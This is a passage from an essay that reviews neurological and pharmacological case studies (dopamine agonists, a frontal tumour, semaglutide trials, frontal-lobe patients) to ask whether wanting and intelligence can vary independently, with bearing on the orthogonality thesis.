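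Baig and colleagues also have some of the best evidence on whether the wants were new. They interviewed 88 patients whose answers to a questionnaire had suggested a problem. Nine had a full disorder, and 29 had milder symptoms. At least 13 of the 29 said their behaviour exaggerated something long-standing. For instance, 10 of the 17 who binged on food had tended to do so before their illness, often under stress. Only 2 of the 9 with a full disorder recalled similar symptoms from before, and the others tended to describe theirs as new or out of character.

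That leaves seven people with apparently new wants, and this count relies on their own memories. People may not like to trace a compulsion back to their earlier tastes. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, a study of 613 patients in Spain, found that those with such disorders were more likely to have had one before and to have been impulsive before they became ill. A new behaviour can also come from an old want. The most common full disorder among Baig's patients was hypersexuality, and nearly everyone already has some interest in sex.

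An agonist could strengthen an existing want or weaken whatever used to restrain it. It might strengthen a want by changing how a person learns. Dopamine normally pauses after a disappointing outcome, and a drug that keeps stimulating dopamine receptors may mask that pause, so that a gambler learns from wins but not from losses. *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson's disease* cites research suggesting that patients with certain frontal lobe problems are more likely to develop a disorder on these drugs, which would fit weaker restraint. Both effects could easily occur together.

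Agonists do not seem simply to increase drive in general. Baig and colleagues found that patients with apathy were more likely to have compulsive symptoms. If someone can be apathetic about most things and compulsive about one, then wanting a particular thing is at least partly separate from having initiative in general.

These studies are poor evidence about intellect. Baig and colleagues used the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a screening test that takes about ten minutes. It can pick up early dementia, but a clever person could lose a lot of reasoning ability and still pass. They also accepted patients whatever their cognitive state, and Parkinson's itself often impairs thinking. The Academy's account of the French study mentions no test of intellect. This is a missed opportunity, because patients who stop a drug can take the same tests on and off it, a comparison that isn't possible with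 stroke patients.

### A tumour and a man's sexual interests

The neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a more disturbing change in 2003, in *Right Orbitofrontal Tumor With Pedophilia Symptom and Constructional Apraxia Sign*. A 40-year-old man began to collect child pornography and made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. After his conviction, he went to hospital with a headache, and doctors found a large tumour affecting the right orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe above the eye. Surgeons removed it and the urges went away. Later, his headaches returned and he began collecting pornography again. A scan showed that the tumour had regrown, and surgeons removed it a second time.

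The behaviour came and went with the tumour, which is unusually good evidence of cause for a single patient. It is weaker evidence that the tumour created a new want. The man said he had never been attracted to children before, but he had been strongly interested in pornography since adolescence. He also said he had known his behaviour was wrong but had been unable to stop himself. The orbitofrontal cortex helps control impulses, so the tumour may have released an attraction that he had previously suppressed or barely noticed. The only evidence against this is his own statement that he had no earlier attraction to children, and he had obvious reasons to say so.

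While he had the tumour, he also had trouble writing and copying simple drawings. Copying uses some of the same spatial abilities as the puzzles in an IQ test, so his case doesn't clearly show desire changing while intelligence stayed the same.

### Drinking less on an appetite drug

Semaglutide imitates GLP-1, a hormone the gut releases after a meal. Doctors prescribe it for diabetes and obesity, and many people who take such drugs say they also lose interest in alcohol. *Adults started GLP-1 drugs—then noticed an unexpected change in one habit* (Gray, 2026) reports a survey in which nearly half of the people who drank when they started a GLP-1 drug said they had cut back within three months. But someone who starts a weight-loss drug may also be trying to live more healthily in other ways, so randomised trials are much better evidence.

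Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, gave 48 people weekly injections of either semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. All had an alcohol problem, but none was trying to cut down. Those on semaglutide reported less craving and had fewer drinks on the days when they drank, but they drank on just as many days.

One part of this trial helps to distinguish weaker desire from stronger restraint. Near the end of treatment, the researchers offered participants their favourite drink in a laboratory and paid them to delay drinking for up to 50 minutes. Participants then had two hours to drink at their own pace. People on semaglutide did not hold off for longer than those on the placebo, but those who drank consumed less. If the drug had improved their self-control, they would probably have held off for longer. It seems more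 likely that they wanted alcohol less, or that a smaller amount satisfied them. This reading is tentative because only 25 people provided complete data on how much they drank.

In a larger trial, *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026) recruited 108 people with obesity who were seeking help for their drinking. Everyone was offered therapy, and half also received up to 2.4 milligrams of semaglutide a week for 26 weeks. Both groups initially drank heavily on about 17 days in 30. By the end, this had fallen to about 5 days on semaglutide and 9 on the placebo, a drop of 41.1 and 26.4 percentage points respectively as a share of all days. Craving also fell further on semaglutide. NIH's *Adding weekly GLP-1 to cognitive behavioral therapy further reduces heavy drinking* (2026) reports the 41.1-point fall as a 41.1%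 reduction, but going from 17 days to 5 is a reduction of about 70%.

Those figures come from the participants' own reports. Klausen and colleagues also measured phosphatidylethanol, which forms in the blood after a person drinks alcohol. It fell in the semaglutide group but did not change on average in the placebo group, even though the placebo group reported drinking a little over half as much as before. They may have exaggerated their progress. The blood test therefore makes the drug's effect more convincing, and it is also a reason to be cautious about any study that relies on people's reports of their own habits.

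Many participants could probably guess which treatment they were receiving. Nausea affected 57% of those on semaglutide and 7% of those on the placebo, and the semaglutide group lost an average of 11 kilograms, compared with 2 in the placebo group. Five people left the placebo group because they had obtained semaglutide elsewhere. Nausea alone probably doesn't explain the result, since it was mostly temporary and the reduction in drinking lasted.

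*GLP-1 Receptor Agonists for Treating Alcohol Use Disorder* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews these two trials and two earlier ones of similar drugs. Together, the four trials show how specific the change is.

| Drug and length of trial | Participants | Drinking | Smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exenatide, 26 weeks | 127 people seeking treatment for drinking | No overall effect on heavy drinking days; a reduction among people with obesity | No effect |
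| Dulaglutide, 12 weeks | 255 smokers trying to quit | Down 29%, a larger fall than on the placebo | No effect |
| Semaglutide, 9 weeks (Hendershot and colleagues) | 48 people not trying to cut down | Fewer drinks per drinking day; no fewer drinking days | Fewer cigarettes among 13 smokers |
| Semaglutide, 26 weeks (Klausen and colleagues) | 108 people with obesity, seeking treatment for drinking | Larger fall in heavy drinking days than on the placebo | No effect among 31 smokers |

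In three of the four trials the drug did not reduce smoking, so these drugs do not weaken every desire equally. But they may act on something broader than the desire for alcohol. In Klausen's semaglutide group, people who lost more weight tended to cut their heavy drinking more. Perhaps the drug reduces appetite for calories, which alcohol supplies, or the reward from eating and drinking in general. Woo and colleagues cite experiments in which semaglutide reduced the rise in dopamine that alcohol causes in mice, and others in which monkeys on the drug drank less alcohol but just as much water.

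The evidence on craving is less consistent. Hedrih (2026), in *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink*, describes another randomised trial in which people on semaglutide had fewer heavy drinking days but did not drink less often. The drug did not eliminate cravings measured in the laboratory. If people can drink less while still craving alcohol, their behaviour is an unreliable guide to how much they want it. A trial with a planned 622 veterans, which was due to start recruiting in August 2026 (ABC11, *Could GLP-1 drugs help treat alcohol addiction?*, 2026), may help to settle the size of the effect.

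Neither Hendershot's nor Klausen's group lists a test of reasoning among its outcomes, so their trials cannot show that intelligence stayed exactly the same while wanting changed. It is still reasonable to assume that a drug for appetite leaves intelligence alone, and doctors would probably have noticed a large decline among so many users. The participants also did not gain a new goal; an existing want became weaker, and Klausen's participants had already decided that they wanted it to.

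### How far the cases support free combination

A physical change in the brain altered what the smokers and gamblers wanted, apparently not by way of their reasoning. The smokers had heard no new argument against cigarettes, and the gamblers had not concluded that gambling would make them money. This counts against the idea that a person's wants simply follow from how well they think. The cases do not reveal a new combination of goals and intelligence, since some clever people already gamble and others don't.

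It is a long way from there to the claim that any goal is possible. Suppose, as a simplification, that people judge an option by adding up how well it serves each of their wants, with some wants weighing more than others:

value = (w₁ × food) + (w₂ × company) + (w₃ × cigarettes) + …

Here w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights. Insula damage seems to push the weight on cigarettes towards zero. Semaglutide lowers the weight on alcohol, and an agonist may raise the weight on gambling or sex. But free combination is a claim about which items could be on the list at all, and none of these cases clearly adds an item. If the tumour or the agonists only weakened restraint, they may not have changed the weights, only how well the person kept to them.

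The wants that changed are also a small and predictable set. People on agonists want more food, sex, purchases or winnings, which people either evolved to want or want because of evolved appetites. The nearest thing to an arbitrary goal is punding, in which some patients on dopamine drugs repeat a pointless activity, such as sorting objects, for hours. This looks a little like Bostrom's machine that counts grains of sand, but the machine would look for another way to count if someone blocked its usual method. A punding patient may just be stuck in a routine, with no particular interest in the result.

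The man with the tumour, unlike the smokers and drinkers, is relevant to the view that sufficiently intelligent beings would necessarily behave morally. He said he knew his conduct was wrong but did it anyway, which suggests that recognising a moral reason is not always enough to control behaviour. A defender of the view could reply that he was ill, was fighting an impulse he disapproved of, and was no more intelligent than many other people. An extremely capable person who endorsed a deeply immoral aim and calmly planned for it would be much harder to explain away.

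The studies also cover a narrow range of intelligence. Joutsa and colleagues found no significant difference in IQ between smokers who lost the urge to smoke and those who kept it, as one would expect if people of any ordinary intelligence can lose it. But the sample was small, and the orthogonality thesis is most controversial for minds far more capable than any human patient.

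## Telling lost initiation from lost goals

A person who has stopped wanting things looks much like a person who still wants them but cannot get started. KD's flatmates could not have told which was true of him by watching him sit at home. If he still had his goals, his case is evidence only about initiation. If he lost them but kept his IQ, his case suggests that intelligence can remain when a person has almost no goals left.

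### Four tests and what they miss

A toy model shows why watching is not enough. Suppose that a person starts an action when

(g × w) + p > 10,

where w is how strongly they want the result, g is how much the brain amplifies that want, and p is the push from anyone who is prompting them. A healthy person with g = 2 and w = 6 reaches 12 without a prompt, and acts. If damage halves g, the total is 6. If it halves w, the total is also 6. The person does nothing in either case.

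Asking patients what they want can help show whether they still have goals, but their answers aren't conclusive. Someone who describes a plan in detail, and is bothered by not carrying it out, probably still has the goal. A patient may, however, only be remembering a goal they once had. People also judge their own wants less accurately than they think. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, describes an experiment in which thirsty volunteers saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Their ratings of their own mood did not change, but those who saw happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink and offered to pay more for it, while those who saw angry faces did the reverse. If healthy people can miss such a change in what they want, a patient could sincerely report a want that is gone.

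Another test is whether a prompt restores action. If it does, the patient can still act, but he may not be acting on a goal of his own. In the model, a prompt worth 5 lifts both patients to 11, so both get up. *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (Loring and Meador, 2006) retells two extreme cases from the neurologist François Lhermitte. One patient was an engineer and the other a woman who had done domestic work, and both had lost part of a frontal lobe to tumour surgery. When Lhermitte quietly said "museum" in an apartment, the engineer began to study the paintings as if he were in a gallery. At a buffet he helped himself to food, while the woman unstacked chairs and offered to serve. Both thought they were acting of their own accord. A prompt that offers a choice is more informative than one that only asks for an action, because the patient has to supply the preference.

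Researchers can also check whether the body responds to a reward that the patient's behaviour ignores, as the skin of Schmidt's patients responded to money that did not affect their grip. A missing response is harder to interpret. *Individuals with sociopathic behavior caused by frontal damage fail to respond autonomically* (Damasio, Tranel and Damasio, 1990) reported that patients with frontal damage responded abnormally to socially meaningful stimuli but normally to simple ones, such as a loud noise. If the study had tested only the social stimuli, one might have concluded that the patients had lost the bodily response altogether. A person may also react to a reward when it arrives but feel nothing at the prospect of it, and only the prospect could move him to seek it.

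Finally, when a treatment restores action, researchers can see whether the old goals come back. The return of particular tastes is better evidence of this than a burst of activity, since dopamine agonists can also cause new compulsions. KD's finding a job is weaker evidence than unpacking his music system would have been, because most people without an income want a job.

Even a clear result would not settle what it means for a goal to survive. A sleeping novelist still wants to finish her book, in the sense that she will return to it when she wakes. An untreated patient may have goals only in that sense, and if his condition is permanent, he will never return to them.

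### EVR, who had plans but could not run his life

EVR, whom Eslinger and Damasio described in 1985, was a successful accountant. When he was 35, surgeons removed a large tumour that was pressing on both his frontal lobes. The operation damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower inner part of the frontal lobes. Loring and Meador report that two years later his verbal IQ was 120 and his performance IQ 108. He completed all six categories of the Wisconsin card sorting test in 70 sorts, whereas the professor with damage to both caudate nuclei had not found the first rule after 50 sorts.

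EVR nevertheless left his job to go into business with a former colleague who had been fired, and lost his savings. Several employers then dismissed him, mostly because he was late and disorganised. He sometimes spent a whole day shaving and washing his hair, and he had to think for a long time about brands and prices before buying even a small item. He refused to part with five broken television sets. After two divorces, he was trying to persuade a third woman to back a business driving wealthy people around the country in a motor home.

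He started these ventures without prompting, so he clearly had initiative. He could also say what he wanted, and he gave sensible answers to questions about other people's dilemmas. He seems to have kept his goals but stopped using them to guide his choices from hour to hour.

He may instead have had no settled goals to follow. Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, review experiments in which patients with similar damage could not keep to simple preferences between foods, colours or famous people. Some chose inconsistently, in a way that can amount to preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. No set of fixed values fits such choices, because it would require

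value(X) > value(Y) > value(Z) > value(X).

A person who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A either has no stable values or does not consult them reliably. In another experiment, patients with ventromedial damage, unlike the comparison groups, kept choosing foods they had already eaten their fill of. They seemed to be choosing by what they used to want, or had wanted an hour earlier.

Gambling experiments suggest a more specific fault in patients with ventromedial damage: the prospect of a later loss does not restrain them. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but cost $1,250 in penalties per ten cards, a net loss of $250. The other two pay $50 a card but cost only $250 in penalties, a net gain of $250. Healthy players learn to avoid the losing decks, and their skin conductance rises before they draw from one. Schneider and Koenigs report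 that these patients keep drawing from the losing decks and show no such rise. A player who did not care about money would presumably draw at random, so the patients' persistence with the higher-paying decks suggests that they still want to win.

All four tests can show whether a patient has a goal, but not whether it is the same goal the patient had an hour ago. EVR's problem may have been that he didn't keep the same goal.

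### Nineteen patients with ventromedial damage

Manohar and Husain (2016), in *Human ventromedial prefrontal lesions alter incentivisation by reward*, measured how strongly reward affects people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. They screened 453 people who had had bleeding around the brain, some of whom had died, and compared eye movement data from 19 with damage confined to the inner frontal lobes with data from 32 healthy people.

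At the start of each trial, a recorded voice announced the most the participant could win: nothing, 10p or 50p. Two discs then lit up, one 80 milliseconds after the other. The participant had to ignore the first and look at the second as fast as possible, and won less the longer they took. The experimenters recorded how fast the eyes moved, how much the pupils widened after the announcement, and how often people looked at the wrong disc.

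Raising the prize from nothing to 50p increased healthy people's peak eye speed from 458 to 489 degrees per second, and the patients' from 443 to 459, about half as much. The patients' pupils also reacted less to the larger prize, and reward had no significant effect on them until 1.4 seconds, compared with about half a second in healthy people. Measuring for only one second would have missed the patients' pupil response.

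Manohar and Husain's patients had a weaker bodily response as well as making less effort, whereas Schmidt's only made less effort. This suggests that the damage in Manohar and Husain's patients affected how much they valued the reward, and not only whether valuing it led them to act. But money reduced their errors much as it did in healthy people, so they still cared about it.

The patients also varied widely around the average. A few were more sensitive to reward than the healthy volunteers, one of them by more than three standard deviations. Patients with more damage in the subcallosal cortex, a small area low on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, tended to speed up more for money and to be less apathetic. Manohar and Husain suggest that this region may regulate reward signals from deeper in the brain. If so, damage there could leave those signals less restrained.

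Thirteen of the 19 patients met the criteria for clinical apathy, and five of them had severe apathy. The severity of their apathy was not significantly related to how much reward sped up their eye movements, although the most apathetic patients should have sped up least if apathy were simply insensitivity to reward. This is weak evidence against a link, because with 19 people the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.6 or stronger. It is still a reason not to treat eye speed as a measure of how much someone wants from life.

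### Wanting and liking

Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson separate two things that people often treat as one when they talk about goals. "Liking" is the pleasure of a reward when it comes. "Wanting", which they put in quotation marks, is the pull of a reward or of anything that signals it. They distinguish this pull from everyday desire, which is a conscious aim that a person could state.

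The distinction came out of experiments on rats. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in their striatum. The rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward on their own. But when experimenters put sugar solution into their mouths, they made the same facial expressions of pleasure as normal rats, such as licking their lips. After being trained to dislike the taste, they gaped in disgust instead, so the lip-licking was not a fixed reflex. Apathetic patients with Parkinson's disease also give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes.

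People can also be drawn to something without knowing it. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge cite, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both were worthless but pressed the cocaine button more, so asking them what they wanted would have given the wrong answer.

"Wanting" has features of both initiation and goal content, because it supplies the energy that starts an action and is a pull towards something in particular. An animal that loses it for everything sits still and seems to have lost initiation, while a smoker who loses it only for cigarettes seems to have changed goals, even if his stated aims are the same as before. Auto-activation deficit and the loss of a single craving may therefore be similar faults that differ in breadth.

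Edmund Rolls's theory, set out in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, separates effort from pleasure less sharply. It holds that the brain specifies a reward once, and that the same specification produces both the effort to get it and the pleasure of having it. One human experiment fits that view fairly well. In *A selective role for right insula–basal ganglia circuits in appetitive stimulus processing*, Vijayaraghavan, Adolphs and colleagues (2013) showed pictures to five people with damage to the insula or basal ganglia on the right, five with damage on the left, and 26 healthy people. Each picture stayed up for 9 seconds unless the viewer pressed keys to keep it longer or get rid of it. Viewers also rated how pleasant each picture was.

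The people with right-sided damage worked to shorten 43% of the pleasant pictures, while healthy people shortened 6%. Those with right-sided damage looked at pleasant pictures for 9.3 seconds on average, against nearly 13 in the other groups. Because 9.3 seconds is so close to the default, the average alone could make them look passive. They also rated the pleasant pictures lower, in line with their efforts to shorten them, so their tastes had changed while their motivation was largely intact. The group had five people, one of whom rarely pressed a key, so the result needs repeating, but the method is good because it lets patients show dislike as well as indifference.

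### A man who lost his cravings

The drug user in Jing and colleagues' summary who stopped using after a methadone overdose seems to have lost both wanting and liking. He is Mr. A in Miller and colleagues' *Anhedonia After a Selective Bilateral Lesion of the Globus Pallidus* (2006). He had swallowed the methadone in an emergency room to hide it, and the overdose starved his brain of oxygen, which caused a small amount of damage to the globus pallidus on both sides.

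Afterwards he had no drug cravings. He still drank an occasional glass of wine with dinner, but said he no longer enjoyed alcohol. Four urine tests over six months supported his account of staying off drugs. He showed no impairment on tests of attention, working memory and executive function.

Mr. A had also become severely depressed, with little energy or pleasure in anything. Depression alone could explain much of this, although KD had pallidal damage and reward insensitivity without being depressed. Miller and colleagues did not measure wanting separately from liking, and they do not report whether encouragement prompted Mr. A to act or whether his cravings returned when his mood improved. He attended a clinic for treatment, so he may still have wanted to feel better, unless somebody else sent him.

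Animal research makes it plausible that the damage had a direct effect. According to *Brain fingerprints of olfaction*, the ventral pallidum is the only place where localised damage has abolished pleasure reactions, and rats with such damage can respond to sweetness with disgust. Mr. A's case matches this only loosely, because his scan showed damage to the inner and outer segments of the globus pallidus, not specifically to the ventral part. Jing and colleagues list a second patient whose methadone overdose damaged the globus pallidus, and who was still off alcohol and opiates ten years later, though nearly dying of an overdose could also lead someone to stop.

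### Sorting the cases

"Not tested" in this table marks a cell for which the published accounts give no result.

| Case | States goals? | Acts when prompted? | Body responds to reward? | Old goals return with treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt's patients | Not tested | Yes, squeezes as instructed | Yes, skin response to money | Not tested |
| KD | Not tested | Yes, in test sessions | Not tested | Partly: more interest in things, and a job |
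| EVR | Yes, many plans | Yes, but also acts unprompted | Not tested individually; abnormal to social stimuli in similar patients | Not tested |
| Mr. A | Reports no cravings | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Manohar and Husain's 19 patients | Not tested | Yes, in the eye movement task | Yes, but weaker and later | Not tested |

No case has a result in every column. The distinction is clearest for Schmidt's patients, who seem to have lost initiation, and for the viewers who pressed keys to get rid of pleasant pictures. Those viewers' preferences had changed. KD probably belongs with Schmidt's patients, although some of his results are missing. Mr. A seems more like someone who lost particular wants, unless depression was the cause.

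EVR fits neither description, and Manohar and Husain's patients still respond to rewards, though to a different degree than healthy people. *Spared and impaired cognitive abilities after bilateral frontal damage*, by Brazzelli, Colombo and colleagues, gives the most direct evidence that initiation can be a matter of degree. It describes PG, a patient who lost much of her frontal lobes to an infection. Afterward, the only activities she started herself were eating and playing games, and she had an enhanced urge for both. In the toy model, halving g raises the level a want must exceed to start an action from 5 to 10. Her urges to eat and play games may have exceeded the higher threshold while her other wants did not.

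## Single dissociation and what "spared intelligence" means

KD had a normal IQ after his strokes but very little initiative. People often argue from cases like his that drive and intelligence depend on separate systems.

1. The lesion greatly reduced the patient's drive.
2. The lesion left the patient's intelligence as it was.
3. If one system produced both, the lesion would have reduced both.
4. Therefore drive and intelligence depend at least partly on different systems.

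Premise 3 is false as a general rule, because damage to a single system can ruin one task and leave another intact. Premise 2 is also doubtful, because an examiner helps the patient through the IQ test and a score can drop a long way and still be normal.

### A single capacity behind both scores

Suppose that answering test questions and running one's own day draw on the same mental capacity, c, which is 1 in a healthy person. The examiner does some of the work during a test, so the test needs only half of it. As percentages of the healthy level, the scores are

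prompted test = 100 × min(1, 2c)

unprompted activity = 100 × c

| Capacity left | Prompted test | Unprompted activity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 50 | 25 |

A patient with half the capacity left scores 100 on the test and does half as much as before when left alone. A neurologist who saw only this patient might well infer two systems, although there is only one. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice called such a pattern a resource artefact. Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, quotes Shallice's example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder to read, so this pattern is no reason to infer that the brain has a separate system for them.

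The worry predates the name. In 1930 the psychologist Karl Lashley reported that rats missing more than 15% of the cortex, from any part of it, had serious trouble with a complex maze they had learned. They could still run a simpler maze after losing as much as 50%. Someone who studied only rats with 30% damage would have found the complex habit disrupted and the simpler one intact, even though Lashley thought both depended on the same cortex. In 1955 Hans-Lukas Teuber raised the same problem about damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, which makes it harder to tell things apart by sight. He warned that even if touch is spared, vision may just be more vulnerable to the damage. That would be "hierarchy of function rather than separate localization".

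If the shared capacity is reasoning power, the artefact does not explain the apathetic patients very well. The example assumes that a healthy person has twice the capacity the test needs, but real IQ tests include questions that most healthy people get wrong, so losing half of one's reasoning power should lower the score considerably. The artefact also does not easily explain the travelling salesman, whose reasoning recovered while his inertia remained. In the example, a recovery from 0.3 to 0.5 would raise the test score from 60 to 100, but it would also raise unprompted activity from 30 to 50, an increase that someone would probably have noticed.

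The artefact is more plausible if the shared capacity is drive, and the patient has enough left to solve a short puzzle. In that case the lesion did damage drive and spare intelligence, but reasoning would stop if the remaining drive were lost. This would suggest that drive and intelligence can be damaged separately but do not operate separately.

Experimenters can reduce the problem by making the two tasks as alike as possible, as Schmidt and colleagues did with their hand grip. Squeezing for money seems unlikely to be much more demanding than squeezing on instruction. No comparison of an IQ test with a person's daily life is nearly as well matched.

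### What the examiner supplies

In *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022) used a typical test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The test has four timed sets of puzzles, such as completing a series or finding the odd one out. Before each set, the experimenter read out the rules and went through three examples. Participants therefore did not have to choose a goal, decide when to start, or judge when they had done enough.

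Some patients with frontal lobe damage do well when tested in an office and very badly at home. The neurologist Marsel Mesulam suggested in 1986 that "the office setting may introduce sufficient external structure" to suppress their difficulties. Burgess, Alderman and colleagues (2009) attributed the gap more to the tests. They argued that standard tests leave out abilities that depend on the foremost part of the frontal lobes, including remembering to do something later and juggling several tasks, and that a better test would reveal the problem even in an office.

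The two explanations affect premise 2 differently. If Mesulam was right, an IQ test measures intelligence while part of the drive comes from outside the patient. If Burgess and colleagues are right, these patients have lost some cognitive abilities as well, and "normal intelligence" overstates what they have kept.

### Errands in a London street

In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991), Shallice and Paul Burgess made the best-known attempt to remove the examiner's help. They studied three people with head injuries that involved the front of the frontal lobes. All three scored well on tests of intelligence, language and perception, and two also did well on various other tests of frontal lobe function.

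Shallice and Burgess gave them two open-ended tests lasting between 15 and 30 minutes. In one, they had 15 minutes to divide between six simple tasks, and could switch whenever they chose within a few rules. In the other, they went to a shopping street near a London hospital to run errands, such as buying a brown loaf and gathering the information they needed to send a postcard, while spending as little as possible. Each errand was easy, but nobody told them when to move on to the next.

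All three patients had severe difficulty with both tests and typically spent too long on one task. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They concluded that the patients could form an intention but could not bring it back to mind later unless something around them signalled it.

So the study strongly supports the claim that people can score well on IQ tests and still be seriously unable to manage without prompts. It doesn't show that the problem is a lack of drive. These patients were willing to do the errands and set off on them, whereas KD didn't make his benefit claim. The study also had only three patients, and Burgess (2000) acknowledges in *Strategy application disorder* that good cases of the pattern are rare.

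In *Impaired behavior on real-world tasks following damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, Daniel Tranel and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger groups. They compared nine patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which EVR's surgery had also affected, eight with damage elsewhere in the prefrontal cortex, 17 with damage outside it, and 20 healthy people. The groups did not differ significantly in IQ, and the three patient groups did not differ on standard executive tests. Everyone had 11 tasks to do in a shopping mall. The patients with ventromedial damage failed significantly more tasks than the healthy people, and group membership accounted for about a third of the variation in task failures.

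The six-task test gave a less clear result. The examiner left the room and watched through a one-way window, so patients had to manage their own time. The nine patients attempted 3.7 tasks on average and healthy people attempted 4.9, but the difference was not statistically significant. This partly supports Mesulam, since the problem was clearer outside the laboratory. With only nine patients, though, the experimenters could easily have missed a real difference on this test.

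Small differences in IQ don't seem to explain why patients have trouble with errands. In *Ecological validity of a simplified version of the multiple errands shopping test*, patients still did worse than healthy people on an easier version of the test after the researchers adjusted for current IQ.

Smith and colleagues reached a similar result with 32 patients, whose lesions were in many parts of the cortex, and 30 healthy people. Their main open-ended test was the Hotel task. Participants had nine minutes to try three sorting jobs, such as putting name tags in alphabetical order, and had to divide the time between the jobs as equally as they could. The clock faced away from them, but they could turn it round. The score was the difference in seconds between the time spent on each job and three minutes, added up across the three jobs.

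| | Patients | Healthy people | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQ | 96 | 107 | 0.6 |
| Hotel task, seconds from equal time | 335 | 158 | 0.8 |
| Wrong answers about everyday situations | 17% | 12% | 0.7 |
| Extra delay in switching tasks after a long run | 0.66 s | 0 s | 1.0 |

Someone who spent almost six of the nine minutes on one job would score 335, and someone who spent a little over four minutes on it would score 158.

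All of these differences remained after adjusting for IQ. But IQ tests measure intelligence imperfectly, so the adjustment removes only part of the effect of lower intelligence. The patients' average IQ was also lower, and this deficit was nearly as large as their deficit on the Hotel task. The results therefore fall far short of showing helplessness with intact intelligence.

The last two rows of the table show patients doing worse than healthy people even when the task prompted them, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they fail only when nobody prompts them. The questions about everyday situations were multiple choice. In the switching task, a shape on the screen indicated which of two judgements to make, although it was easy to miss.

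Smith and colleagues suggest that realistic tasks are sensitive to brain damage because they combine many mental processes, any of which can fail. If each process works 95% of the time, a patient would solve a puzzle that needs two processes about 90% of the time (0.95²), but complete an errand that needs ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). On this view, a patient could fail at errands with no specific loss of initiative. This explanation fits their finding that the people who did badly on one realistic task mostly weren't the ones who did badly on another.

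### Whether a normal score hides a decline

Doctors rarely have an IQ score from before the injury, so they have to estimate one. They commonly ask the patient to read aloud words with irregular spellings, such as "yacht". Patients usually learned these words long before the injury and tend to remember them afterward, so the number they can pronounce gives a rough idea of their earlier IQ. Doctors can also estimate it from the patient's education and occupation. Studies of wounded soldiers can sometimes use actual scores from before the injury, because armies often test recruits when they join.

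Estimates of a patient's earlier intelligence based on reading aloud are too rough to detect a modest loss. If an estimate has a standard error of 8 points, a patient has to score about 13 points below it before the difference is clearly more than error. A man who dropped from 115 to 105 would seem to have kept his intelligence. Damage to the language areas can also impair reading aloud, which lowers the estimate and makes a decline even harder to detect.

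An overall IQ score can also stay high because, as *Binet's Error* explains, standard tests mix fluid intelligence with crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and vocabulary a person has already acquired. The neuroscientist John Duncan argues that frontal damage mainly affects the fluid part. Someone with a lifetime of general knowledge can therefore lose a lot of problem-solving ability and still get a normal overall score.

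Duncan's theory also challenges separability more directly. He thinks fluid intelligence largely consists of setting up goals and subgoals and keeping them in force while working on a problem. One piece of evidence is goal neglect, which *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* defines as breaking the rules of a task despite understanding them. In Duncan's test, people watch a rapid stream of paired letters and digits and must report only the letters on one side, changing sides when a signal appears. They can remember these instructions and still fail to follow them.

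If Duncan is right, holding on to a goal is part of reasoning, so no lesion could remove every kind of goal pursuit and leave fluid intelligence intact. But the experimenter sets the goals in his test. A person might be good at following the instruction "report the letters on the right" for a minute and still have no wishes of their own about how to spend the afternoon.

### Comparing one patient's two scores

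Researchers traditionally claimed a dissociation when one score was within the normal range and the other was below it. That rule is too lenient. With a cutoff two standard deviations below average, a patient who scored 1.9 below on one test and 2.1 below on another would qualify, although the scores are almost the same. John Crawford, Paul Garthwaite and colleagues therefore also require the difference between the two scores to be statistically significant.

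This example compares an invented patient with 16 healthy men. The men average 105 on a reasoning test (standard deviation 14) and start an average of 10 activities when left alone for an afternoon (standard deviation 2.4). The patient scores 98 and starts 4 activities, which puts him 0.5 standard deviations below average in reasoning and 2.5 below in starting activities.

To check each score separately, Rittmo and McIntosh, in *The R package singcar*, give the formula

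t = (patient's score − group mean) / (s × √((n + 1)/n))

where s is the group's standard deviation and n is its size. The square root allows for the uncertainty of an average based on only 16 men. For reasoning, t is −0.49, and about a third of healthy men would do worse. For starting activities, t is −2.43, and only about 1 in 70 would do worse. So he has a clear deficit in one and none in the other.

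The test of the difference also depends on r, the correlation between the two scores in healthy people. Leaving out two very small terms, Crawford and Garthwaite's formula is

t ≈ (z₁ − z₂) / √( ((n + 1)/n) × (2 − 2r + 2(1 − r²)/(n − 1)) )

where z₁ and z₂ are the patient's distances from average in standard deviations. With r = 0.5 and a gap of 2, t is about 1.84. Around 9% of healthy men would have a gap at least that large in one direction or the other, so the result misses the usual 5% threshold. Had he started three activities instead of four, it would have passed. Such a fragile result is typical of a small comparison group, and Rittmo and McIntosh warn that single-case studies have little power to detect real differences.

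The formula can also err in the other direction, indicating a difference that isn't there when a patient scores far below normal on both tests. When both scores are eight standard deviations below average, this happens nearly 35% of the time.

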